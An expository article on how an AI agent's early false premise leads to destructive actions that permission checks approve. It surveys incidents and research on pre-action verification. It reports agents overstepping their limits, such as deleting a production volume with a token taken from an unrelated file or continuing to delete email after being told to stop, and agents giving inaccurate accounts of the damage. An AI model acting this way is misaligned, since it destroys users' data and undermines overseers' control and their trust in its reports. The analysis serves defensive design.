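# How an early false premise in an agent's reasoning leads to a later action that passes permission checks

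## What a permission check examines and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It reads a file, queries a database or sends a message, then uses the result to choose the next step. A task can take dozens or hundreds of steps, some of which delete data or move money, so the people who deploy agents put permission checks between the model and its tools. A permission check is a test, applied by a rule, a second model or a person, that decides whether one proposed action may run. These checks are good at stopping actions the agent isn't authorized to take, but they do much less to stop authorized actions based on factual mistakes. An agent can adopt a false premise early in a task, carry it through dozens of steps, and then act on it with a call that every check approves.

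A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task. A premise is a claim about the world, the user's wishes or the agent's authority that must be true for an action to be right. An upstream error is a mistake at a step before the harmful action. A consequential action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, and a last-step check is a permission check just before such an action runs.

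### Where the check sits

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model reads its context, which includes the user's instructions and the results of earlier actions, and proposes an action. Software outside the model executes the action and appends the result to the context, then the loop repeats. The sequence of actions isn't fixed in advance, because each one depends on how the model interprets the context at that point. Since the context grows at every turn, a conclusion from step 3 is normally still there as text when the model chooses step 41.

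The permission check happens after the agent proposes a call and before the call runs. The essay *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) places a "policy enforcement point" there, a component that submits each proposed call to a policy engine. Permitted calls go on to the tool, and refusals go back to the agent, which makes a new plan. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) compares this moment to the commit point of a transaction, after which the operation can't simply be cancelled and repairing a failure takes a further action to compensate for it.

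A single permission check can involve several tests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each tool call first goes through hooks (scripts the operator supplies), then deny rules, then ask rules, which require a person to decide. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code then applies the session's permission mode and the allow rules, and a callback lets the operator's program decide any call that is still unresolved. The rules are binding because they are enforced outside the model. Anthropic explains in its guide to permissions that a written instruction shapes what Claude attempts but doesn't change what Claude Code allows. Claude can read a file in the working directory without any rule permitting it, which is sensible because reading changes nothing.

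### The case of orders_2

In an invented example, a company keeps its shop's orders in several databases, and an engineer tells an agent to remove the old test data from the order system. One of the databases, orders_2, is live and holds customers' orders. A nightly job copies it into the test database, so its name appears in the test environment section of a configuration file. At step 3, the agent opens this file, mistakes the source of the copy for its destination, and concludes that orders_2 is the test copy.

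The next thirty-seven steps cause no harm. The agent deletes stale test files, switches off two unused test jobs, measures the size of each database, and writes "orders_2 (test)" in its task notes. At step 41 it asks to delete orders_2.

The agent has ordinary permissions. An administrator gave it a maintenance role that can create and delete databases, because test copies are created and deleted every week. The role is limited to databases whose names begin with "orders". The engineer has the same rights and could have deleted orders_2 by hand. Five common checks apply to the request.

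| Check | What it reads | Result at step 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential | The token that comes with the call | Passes: the token is genuine, current and the agent's own |
| Role | The operations open to the agent's role | Passes: the maintenance role may delete databases |
| List of allowed targets | The name of the target | Passes: the name begins with "orders" |
| Rule on arguments | The text or values of the call | Passes: one database, its name in full, no wildcard |
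| Approval prompt | A person reads a description and the command | Passes: the engineer asked for test data to go, and clicks Yes |

The first four checks all compare the call with something a person wrote earlier. The two standard schemes, role-based and attribute-based access control, decide whether a subject may act on a resource based on the subject's role or on attributes. Muruaga objects that they judge each request in isolation. Rules on arguments examine the call in more detail but make the same kind of comparison. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern for the command text, so `Bash(git log *)` allows only git log commands. Deny and ask rules can also match the literal value of a single parameter. An operator could write a rule that forbids deleting orders_2, but someone would first have to know that the rule was needed.

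An approval prompt is different because a person can bring knowledge that the request does not contain. An engineer who remembered that orders_2 was live would click No. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses the word "prescript" for a rule that lets a person judge whether an access is needed before it happens. Much of that judgment depends on what the person sees. The sample prompt in Anthropic's guide shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a line stating that the command requires approval. For orders_2, the description would be something like "Delete old test database", which repeats the agent's mistake.

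Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence on how carefully people read these prompts. It reports that users approve 97% of them, and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people guarding their own data may do better. But the commands in the experiment were plainly dangerous, while a request to delete a test database looks routine in a task about deleting test data.

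The automatic reviewer is a second model that checks actions in place of the person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an original design in which the reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and they removed tool results because those can contain planted instructions. They tuned the reviewer to catch honest mistakes, among other things. Their example, in which the agent "thinks a resource is test-scoped when it's shared", is close to orders_2.

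Such a reviewer might well refuse the deletion. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user writes "cancel my job", the agent picks the job with the most similar name, and the reviewer blocks the call because the user may have meant another job. The engineer never named orders_2 either. But the reviewer would have the same reason to refuse if the agent had read the configuration file correctly and asked to delete the real test copy. The file would show whether the agent had the right target, but it is part of what the designers removed from the reviewer's view. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. By August 2026, the company had started to give the reviewer some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and what uncommitted work a destructive git command would discard.

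OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent can review the request, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. This review covers more than checking the request against a list would, but it is still unclear how the reviewing agent would learn that orders_2 is live.

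### The missing proposition

The deletion is right only if one thing is true: orders_2 is the test copy. None of the five checks tests that. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to one another, writes its check out as a formula, which makes the gap easy to see. A monitor permits an action under a capability (a grant of authority) only when six conditions hold together. With small letters for the action and capitals for the grant, they come to this:

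$$
h = H \;\land\; p \preceq P \;\land\; o \in O \;\land\; \ell \subseteq L \;\land\; s \in S \;\land\; \text{chain active}
$$

The actor $h$ that proposes the action must be the holder $H$ of the grant, and the action's purpose $p$ must fall within the grant's purpose $P$. The grant must include the operation $o$, the labels $\ell$ on the data and the sink, or destination, $s$. Every grant in the chain behind this one must still be active. The check denies the action if any of these conditions fails.

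Deleting orders_2 meets all the conditions. The agent has the grant, and it believes its purpose is to remove test data. Deletion is an allowed operation and orders_2 is an allowed target. Only the labels could reveal the error. If someone had labelled the contents "live" and the grant covered only "test", the fourth condition would fail, but a label such as "order data" fits both copies, so the call passes. *DelegateGuard* also records which channel of the context influenced the action, so some trace of the configuration file might survive, but that field is used only for evaluation, not for the decision.

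Other designs do more than test set membership. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) separates the conditions a program can decide from the question of whether an action still serves the user's goal, which it leaves to a "semantic oracle", an idealised judge of meaning. Bhatia and Neuman make much the same distinction. They argue that whether an action would follow the rules has a yes-or-no answer, but whether it would do what the user wanted has only a probable one, because nobody can inspect the user's mind, even afterwards.

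The premise about orders_2 doesn't fit neatly into that division. The engineer clearly wants test data deleted and everything else kept. The mistake is about a fact that anyone could check in the right records. A judge who fully understood the goal but knew nothing about the database would find that the deletion serves the goal.

### Reference monitors, least privilege and the confused deputy

The idea of a single checkpoint that every access must pass goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which calls it the reference monitor. The monitor checks each reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of reference. The list can take the form of a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson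 requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

In the matrix for the order system, the cell for the agent and orders_2 contains "delete", so the check allows the deletion without examining anything else. The matrix has no place for the reason behind a request. Adding one would be hard because the checking mechanism must be small, and a mechanism that had to determine which database is live would need extensive access to the systems around it.

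This tradition did not set out to handle honest error. Anderson's panel complained that the controls of its day existed only to contain accidents, because designers had assumed a benign environment. The panel focused instead on malicious users. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined protection to exclude features that are useful only for preventing mistakes.

Their principle of least privilege does help, though. It holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Granting access to only the real test copy would have protected orders_2. But to write that grant, the administrator would first have had to establish which database was the test copy, and the engineer had left that to the agent.

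Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a program that misused valid authority. A compiler at Tymshare, a timesharing company, had a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. He recommends capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output with a token from the user.

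Like the compiler, the orders_2 agent had real authority, and the system correctly confirmed it. But here nobody gave the agent a misleading name or used it to reach something they couldn't otherwise access. Capabilities would have helped if the engineer had handed over a token for one particular database along with the task. Instead, the engineer asked for "old test data" and left the agent to find it, which is the kind of work people largely use agents for.

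*AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for an adversarial version of this failure, in which an agent treats content that an attacker has influenced as sufficient justification for an action with side effects. An email address can be well formed and appear in a document the agent has read, yet still be the wrong destination. Similarly, orders_2 was a correct parameter, but that did not justify the action. Distrusting the source would not have prevented the orders_2 error, because the configuration file was accurate and the agent misread it.

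### Three failures that look alike

After a database is lost, the log shows that an agent used a valid credential to make a destructive call. Quite different kinds of fault could leave the same log. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have had to be different for the action to be right.

Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The agent was exceeding its permission, and the proper defence is a check that compares the action with what was permitted. That comparison can be hard when the permission is a sentence in English. Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered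 the action. Anthropic gives no separate figure for honest mistakes.

In other cases, each step is permitted on its own but the combination is not. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents by doing both. Sending the email would have been fine if the agent hadn't read the documents, so the check has to consider earlier steps. Muruaga's design records the history of the session and refuses any action whose type completes a forbidden combination. Muruaga tested it on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run. The rate of successful leaks fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four domains, but useful work also fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

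Neither remedy addresses the orders_2 case. The permission already covered the deletion, and a correct run would also read a configuration file before deleting a test database. If orders_2 had been the test copy, the same call under the same permission would have been right. The agent took a permitted action for a false reason, and Muruaga places such an action outside the design's scope, which does not include "whether a single authorized action is the right one". Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) model belief, intention and permission separately in *SoK*, and likewise observe that what an agent is allowed to do may differ from what it should do.

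The action can be less dramatic than a deletion. *The Hard Part of Agentic AI Is Authority, Not Accuracy* (Hunt, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent assigned to update some records. Two steps before the update, the agent hallucinates a date, which it then uses in the condition that selects which rows to change. The statement is valid, so the database runs it without an error, and the agent reports success. Nobody notices the mistake for six weeks. The company keeps backups for only thirty days, so by then it has none from before the update.

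## Cases in which an agent did damage with valid permissions

Hunt's agent and the orders_2 agent are both invented, but real agents have caused similar losses. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to reconstruct the task, the agent's mistaken belief, the action that followed and the checks that allowed it. The evidence that the agent held the mistaken belief is much stronger in some cases than in others.

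### The course platform and the swapped state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving a new project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and Claude Code was doing most of the work. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), describes what happened in detail.

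Grigorev managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes them according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it has created, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. Claude advised him to keep the new project separate from the course platform, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of existing resources and started to create them all again. Grigorev stopped it partway and asked Claude to find and delete only the new duplicates. While Claude worked on that, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the two sets. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file, which listed the live course platform, replaced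 the new one without Grigorev noticing.

Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one at a time, so Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. This reasoning was right only if the state file listed nothing but duplicates. That was true until Claude unpacked the archive, so running the command a little earlier would probably have done what Grigorev wanted.

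AWS accepted the request because the credentials were valid. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev added that he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts. He had also told Claude not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. A permission prompt might not have stopped the command, though, because he saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and agreed with it. Although he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, he was unaware that the file had changed.

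The command deleted the database, the private network and the load balancers. It also deleted two and a half years of student submissions and the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it after 24 hours. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". But by Grigorev's own account, the missing file led only to the duplicates. The live data would not have been deleted without the later swap, which Claude made in the middle of the run.

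### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. According to *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files* (2025), in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

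The agent then moved the files one by one. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the destination's name. The first file therefore took the name of the missing folder, and each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file was left.

Gupta had asked the agent to move the files, so each move matched his request. In its later apology, which frontpage reproduces in a copy of a Hacker News discussion, the agent mentions a restriction to the project folder. That restriction did not protect the files because they were in that folder, and Gupta did not get them back.

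He concluded that the agent never checked whether the new folder existed. He also wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works and had prepared the technical analysis with AI's help, so the exact mechanism is likely but not certain.

Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolation, describes a related accident from November 2025. Claude Code had created a folder named "~" by mistake. It later tried to remove this folder with `rm -rf ~`, but an unquoted "~" on the command line stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

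### A live database in place of a disposable one

Late in July 2026, a developer on Reddit reported that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the database of a personal web project after being asked to rework the site's comparison pages. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair problems in the database's structure without asking.

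The agent used Prisma, a toolkit that records each change to a database's structure as a "migration". To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database without warning at the start of every run. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares database structures, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

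Antipov concludes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing the address was live but wrongly believing that a comparison would not change the data. Either way, the agent acted on a false premise. The public accounts don't show that it held this premise before the step in which it issued the command, so this case is weaker evidence that an early error can lead to a much later action.

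The credential was valid and the developer had allowed the agent to run such commands. The wipe affected all 22 tables, which held data including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't contain them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Other agents have reached live data through an address that was already configured. Madden mentions an agent that was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables, which were live because the project's settings file pointed at production. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces another loss to an agent that picked up the production address from its working folder. The agent had not searched for production credentials, and the same command would have done no damage with a local address.

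### PocketOS and the staging volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

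When Crane asked why, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, the agent formed the false belief sometime between the mismatch and the deletion. To delete the volume, which held the production database, the agent took an access token from a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, writes that Railway gave every token full powers with no way to narrow them. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that narrower tokens existed but this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both sides agree that the token was genuine and allowed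 the deletion, which is what matters for the permission check. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but at the time the route the agent used carried them out immediately.

This case fits the pattern only partly, because the false belief explains the scale of the damage better than it explains the decision to delete. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and by its own account its written rules forbade destructive git commands without a user's request. The deletion would have gone beyond the task even if the volume had belonged only to staging.

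Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a copy that was three months old and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway also had backups elsewhere and recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

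### Summer Yue's inbox

In Summer Yue's case, the agent's false premise was about its own authority. Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email in February 2026. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction to go through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox.

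Her real inbox was much larger. By her account, its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens earlier context to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent then acted as if it could delete mail without asking. One of its commands included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list.

The agent had access to the mailbox, and the condition on that access was only a sentence in its context. Yue sent the agent four messages in four minutes, three of them telling it to stop, but it kept running commands. She ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

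Yue attributes the deletions to compaction, but nobody has independently confirmed this. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session log or full transcript is public and that the vendor has published no analysis. Another instruction could have overridden the one to wait, such as Yue's encouragement to be proactive. A lost instruction also can't fully explain the deletions, because the agent continued after she told it to stop.

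### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

Several of these agents produced a confession afterwards, and newspapers tend to quote them at length. A confession is new text that the model generates from its context when asked "why did you do that?", although it looks like testimony from the only witness. The context may still contain the earlier calls, their results and some of the reasoning, but by then it also contains the damage and a question from an unhappy user. An explanation can fit all of that well without describing what led to the call.

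Programmers in the Hacker News thread about Gemini CLI argued over whether to ask a model why it acted as it did. One suggested inventing a history and asking the model to explain actions it never took, predicting that it would supply reasons for them. Another thought the question was still worth asking, because the model can reread a long context quickly and may find, for example, that a tool never reported a failed command. These forum opinions are compatible, because rereading the context can show what information the agent had but not necessarily how the agent used it.

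In two cases, people checked the agent's account of the damage and found it wrong. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes Lemkin as saying he found that the rollback worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account. The Gemini agent wrote that its commands had sent Gupta's files to an unknown location, but Gupta's analysis found that the files had overwritten one another.

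The PocketOS confession matters more, because it is the only evidence of what that agent believed. Parts of it could be checked against a log, which would show whether the agent had read Railway's documentation or looked up which environments shared the volume. The statement that it guessed the deletion would stay within staging is harder to test, because an agent that had never considered the question could have written much the same thing after learning that the production data was gone. The difference matters to a reviewer, who might find a wrong belief that the agent wrote down before acting, but would find no such record if the agent had never considered the deletion's scope.

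Yue's agent also admitted that it had violated her instructions. It could have learned this from her later messages, so the admission fits her explanation as well as it fits the possibility that the agent still had the original instruction and ignored it.

Evidence from before the action, or from outside the model, is better than the model's own account afterward. In Grigorev's case, the state file and the list of deleted resources establish the error regardless of what Claude said about it. Wisp's investigators read every database-related workflow in their automated deployment system and found that the system could run only two safe commands, so they ruled it out as the cause.

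### What incident reports cannot show

Many incidents have only one original source, even when several articles cover them. *Incident 1676* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, covers the Supabase case, and its three reports are the developer's Reddit post and two commentaries. One commentary places the event in early August, but the database dates it to 28 July, and Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (2026) relies on a Reddit post, which its author has since removed, for its report that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

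Later summaries introduce new errors. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as a product that Anthropic operates, while Crane treats Cursor as a separate vendor running Anthropic's model. The OECD's AI-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. That matched Crane's first account, but Railway later recovered all the data.

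The people closest to an incident often have something at stake as well. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Railway was defending its service. Madden's article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. These interests don't make the accounts false, and the points on which Crane and Railway agree are more credible because the two were in dispute.

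The reports also rarely give the number of steps between the mistake and the damage. They do give clock times, such as ten minutes for the Supabase session and about an hour for Grigorev's. In the Gemini case the gap seems to have been very short. Only Yue's account clearly involves a run long enough to overflow the context, and the cause of that incident is unconfirmed. None of the five is a documented example of a false premise that went uncorrected for dozens of steps, as one did in the orders_2 story.

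These cases also can't show how common such losses are. Each became public because something went missing and someone chose to write about it. Nobody has counted the runs in which agents deleted the right thing or held a false belief that did no harm. Three of the five incidents involved Claude models, which could reflect a weakness in the models or the number of people who use them for this kind of work.

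The same gap affects any judgement about permission checks. Every check in these five stories failed, because a story in which the check worked would not have been an incident. If Grigorev had looked at the state file and refused the `terraform destroy`, he would probably have had no reason to write a post-mortem. Estimating how often checks succeed would require logs of ordinary runs, including refused actions, and someone to judge which refusals were right.

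## The view that the check before an action should test the facts

The premise behind Grigorev's `terraform destroy` became false partway through the run, so an early check would have missed it. A check that opened the state file just before the command ran would have found the live course platform listed there.

There is a good argument for keeping the check just before the action and having it test facts as well as permissions. A false belief does no damage until the agent acts on it, so checking every consequential action provides a chance to prevent the damage each time. The check also doesn't depend on how the agent went wrong. A misread file, a guess or an outdated note can lead an agent to delete the wrong database, and checking that database's recent traffic would expose the mistake in each case. Finally, the check can use the current state of the system, which may have changed since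 the agent last looked.

### A boundary that every action must cross

A factual check is no use if the agent can go around it. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, designs a boundary between an agent and its tools that closes off the other routes. When the agent proposes an action, the software first rewrites it in a standard form, with fields for the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the context and how much the action could affect. "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls with the same meaning all become one record. The rewriting discards the agent's explanation of why it wants to act. A function then takes the action $A$, the policies $P$ and the state of the system $S$, and returns one of three decisions:

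$$
\mathcal{B}(A, P, S) \in \{\text{permit}, \text{defer}, \text{deny}\}
$$

The same inputs always give the same decision. If a policy is missing or the software crashes, the action doesn't run. A deferred action waits, for example for a person's approval. The approval changes $S$, and the function runs again. Tools accept an action only with a signed permit for that exact record. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a similar function, which also keeps language models out of the decision and denies by default.

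Neither design would have prevented the deletion of orders_2, because the agent's role allowed it. Fatmi leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope, arguing that judging it would make the system non-deterministic.

But $S$ could also hold facts for the check to test. Fatmi uses it for things like budgets, request counts and approvals. If it also recorded which databases had received orders in the past day, a policy could forbid deleting those databases, and the function would stay deterministic. Fatmi advises against remote lookups while the function runs, so another component would have to query the databases first and put the results into $S$.

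### From permissions to preconditions

A precondition is a premise stated so that software can test it before the action. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent handling a refund for order 4821. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and proposes to pay. A monitor keeps a list of established facts: the customer has logged in, the order exists, and the customer has not yet shipped the goods back. The refund tool requires that the goods have arrived, so the monitor blocks the payment even though the agent is allowed to issue refunds. The agent then checks where the goods are.

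Someone has to choose the preconditions well. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), each tool has a list of the kinds of thing the agent must identify before using it, such as a recipient for an email tool or a calendar event for a tool that cancels meetings. A call may run only if the agent has found a concrete identifier of the right type for each item. This stops an agent from putting a vague name into a call, but orders_2 is the exact identifier of a real database and would pass. A precondition that protected the database would have to concern how the company uses it, such as "no application has written to it in the past day".

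A fact can also change after the agent reads it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines tasks in which one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. Security researchers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and they usually worry about an attacker exploiting it. Grigorev's state file changed in such a gap with no attacker involved. Moving the check to the last step shortens the gap to the time between the check's reading and the action. To remove it, the tool would have to test the condition and act in a single operation, as a database transaction can.

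### StateMirror and the assumptions in a command

Writing preconditions by hand for every tool is slow. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, derive them automatically from the commands of coding agents. They call a tool call hallucinated if it assumes something false about its environment. Let $\phi(a)$ be the set of conditions that action $a$ assumes, and $s$ the state of the environment just before it. The false assumptions are

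$$
H(a, s) = \{\, p \in \phi(a) : p \text{ is false in } s \,\}
$$

and the call is hallucinated if this set has any members. Such calls are common. The researchers found at least one in 43.9% of 4,398 recorded runs.

StateMirror first converts the proposed command into a common format. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror reads the script too. It then parses the text and lists the conditions the command depends on. For example, the line `from dvc import DVC` requires an available package called dvc that defines something called DVC. Read-only probes test each condition against the actual files and packages. In this case, the package exists but contains no DVC, so StateMirror reports the false condition to the agent before the script runs. StateMirror uses no language model, and the median check takes 1.5 milliseconds.

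Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had judged 1,401 of these hallucinated. StateMirror caught 1,011 of them, or 72.2%, and raised 64 false alarms among the 1,107 sound actions. The best of three language models that judged the same actions caught 53.5%, with 330 false alarms and a median time of almost 18 seconds. The models worked from a condensed description of the environment and couldn't look at the files themselves, so their weaker results are better evidence that looking at the files helps than that the models judge poorly.

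The researchers then let StateMirror block actions in 79 live runs where it had found a false assumption. Blocking cut the agent's working time by 15.8% and its use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking. This is to be expected, because most of these commands would have failed with an error message anyway, and a failed import does no harm. Commands that succeed despite a false assumption are more dangerous.

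Gemini CLI's loss of Gupta's files was one such case. A probe could have detected that the destination folder was missing, but the Windows command that moves a file can also rename it, which needs no such folder. A program that read only the command could not tell whether the agent meant to move the file or rename it.

### Exact checks and informed guesses

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures from silent ones. In a clean failure, the action doesn't take effect and returns an error, so the agent can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place and raises no error. A check before the action is meant to turn silent failures into clean ones without refusing too many correct actions.

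Althoubi's first test used 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. The commands fell into five equal groups: valid commands, and those with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option. The verifier runs the shell's own parser, checks whether the program is installed, and compares the options with the tool's help text.

The parser and the program lookup are exact because they test the property that makes a command invalid. They rejected no valid commands, and they caught half of the invalid ones because two of the four equal groups in the test were the errors they look for. The comparison with the help text is less certain, since help texts are incomplete. Adding it raised detection to 95.8%, but the verifier then rejected 198 valid commands, or 10.0%. Each used an option that the tool accepts but that the verifier had not found in the documentation.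 Althoubi therefore suggests that the exact checks should block a command and the help text check should only warn. The exact checks still need some care, because the program lookup misses aliases and functions defined in the shell.

The second test concerned edits to source code. An agent can ask to "replace lines 40–52", or it can quote the code it wants to replace. Althoubi shifted the files by one line after the agent was supposed to have read them, and the line-number edits silently corrupted 99.1% of them. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never did this, because they failed with an error if the quoted text was missing. Looser matching let more edits through but put 2.3% of them in the wrong place. A stricter tool that rejects ambiguous matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for loose matching.

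An edit that quotes the old code shows what the agent expects to find in the file, so the tool can check whether the agent is right. An edit that gives only a line number doesn't include that expectation, and neither does a request to delete orders_2. A deletion tool could require the agent to state what it believes about the database, such as that no application has written to it for thirty days, and refuse if the belief is false. The deletion at step 41 would then have failed without doing any damage.

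Althoubi's checks don't test whether a valid command is the right one. The errors were also artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of which were valid, so the results don't show how often agents make these mistakes.

### Looking for evidence against an action

A check needs some understanding of the task to judge whether a command is the right one, which again requires a language model. *ACCORD* (2026) adds a second agent that intercepts each proposed write (an action that changes data) and gathers the evidence needed for that write. Letting the main agent explore more at the start of the task is less effective, because it isn't yet clear which write will be proposed. By the time one is, the relevant fact may be many steps back in the context or missing.

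Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that looking for support is the wrong approach. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and confirm the guest list on the invitation, and still charge someone who cancelled by message. Their method, BLACKSWAN, asks what facts would show the action to be wrong and then goes to look for them. It has three steps:

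1. **Expect.** The model states what the proposed write should accomplish, before it gathers any new evidence.
2. **Suspect.** The model lists up to five specific ways in which the write could be wrong. It might act on the wrong record, miss some of the records, use a wrong value, overlook something already in the account, or fail to do what the user's words ask for. Each doubt must refer to a particular value or argument in the code.
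3. **Test.** The model uses read-only calls to settle each doubt, and marks it confirmed, dismissed or deferred. A single confirmed doubt blocks the write, and the agent drafts a new one using the evidence.

The model has to finish its list of doubts before it starts testing them, because otherwise it tends to list only those that look easy to dismiss.

Oh and colleagues tested the method mainly on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications in which an agent carries out requests for a fictitious user. On the harder tasks, the agent completed 84.7% with BLACKSWAN and 58.4% with no check. *ACCORD* had reported 69.8% for its own method, and Oh and colleagues got 63.5% when they rebuilt it from its description.

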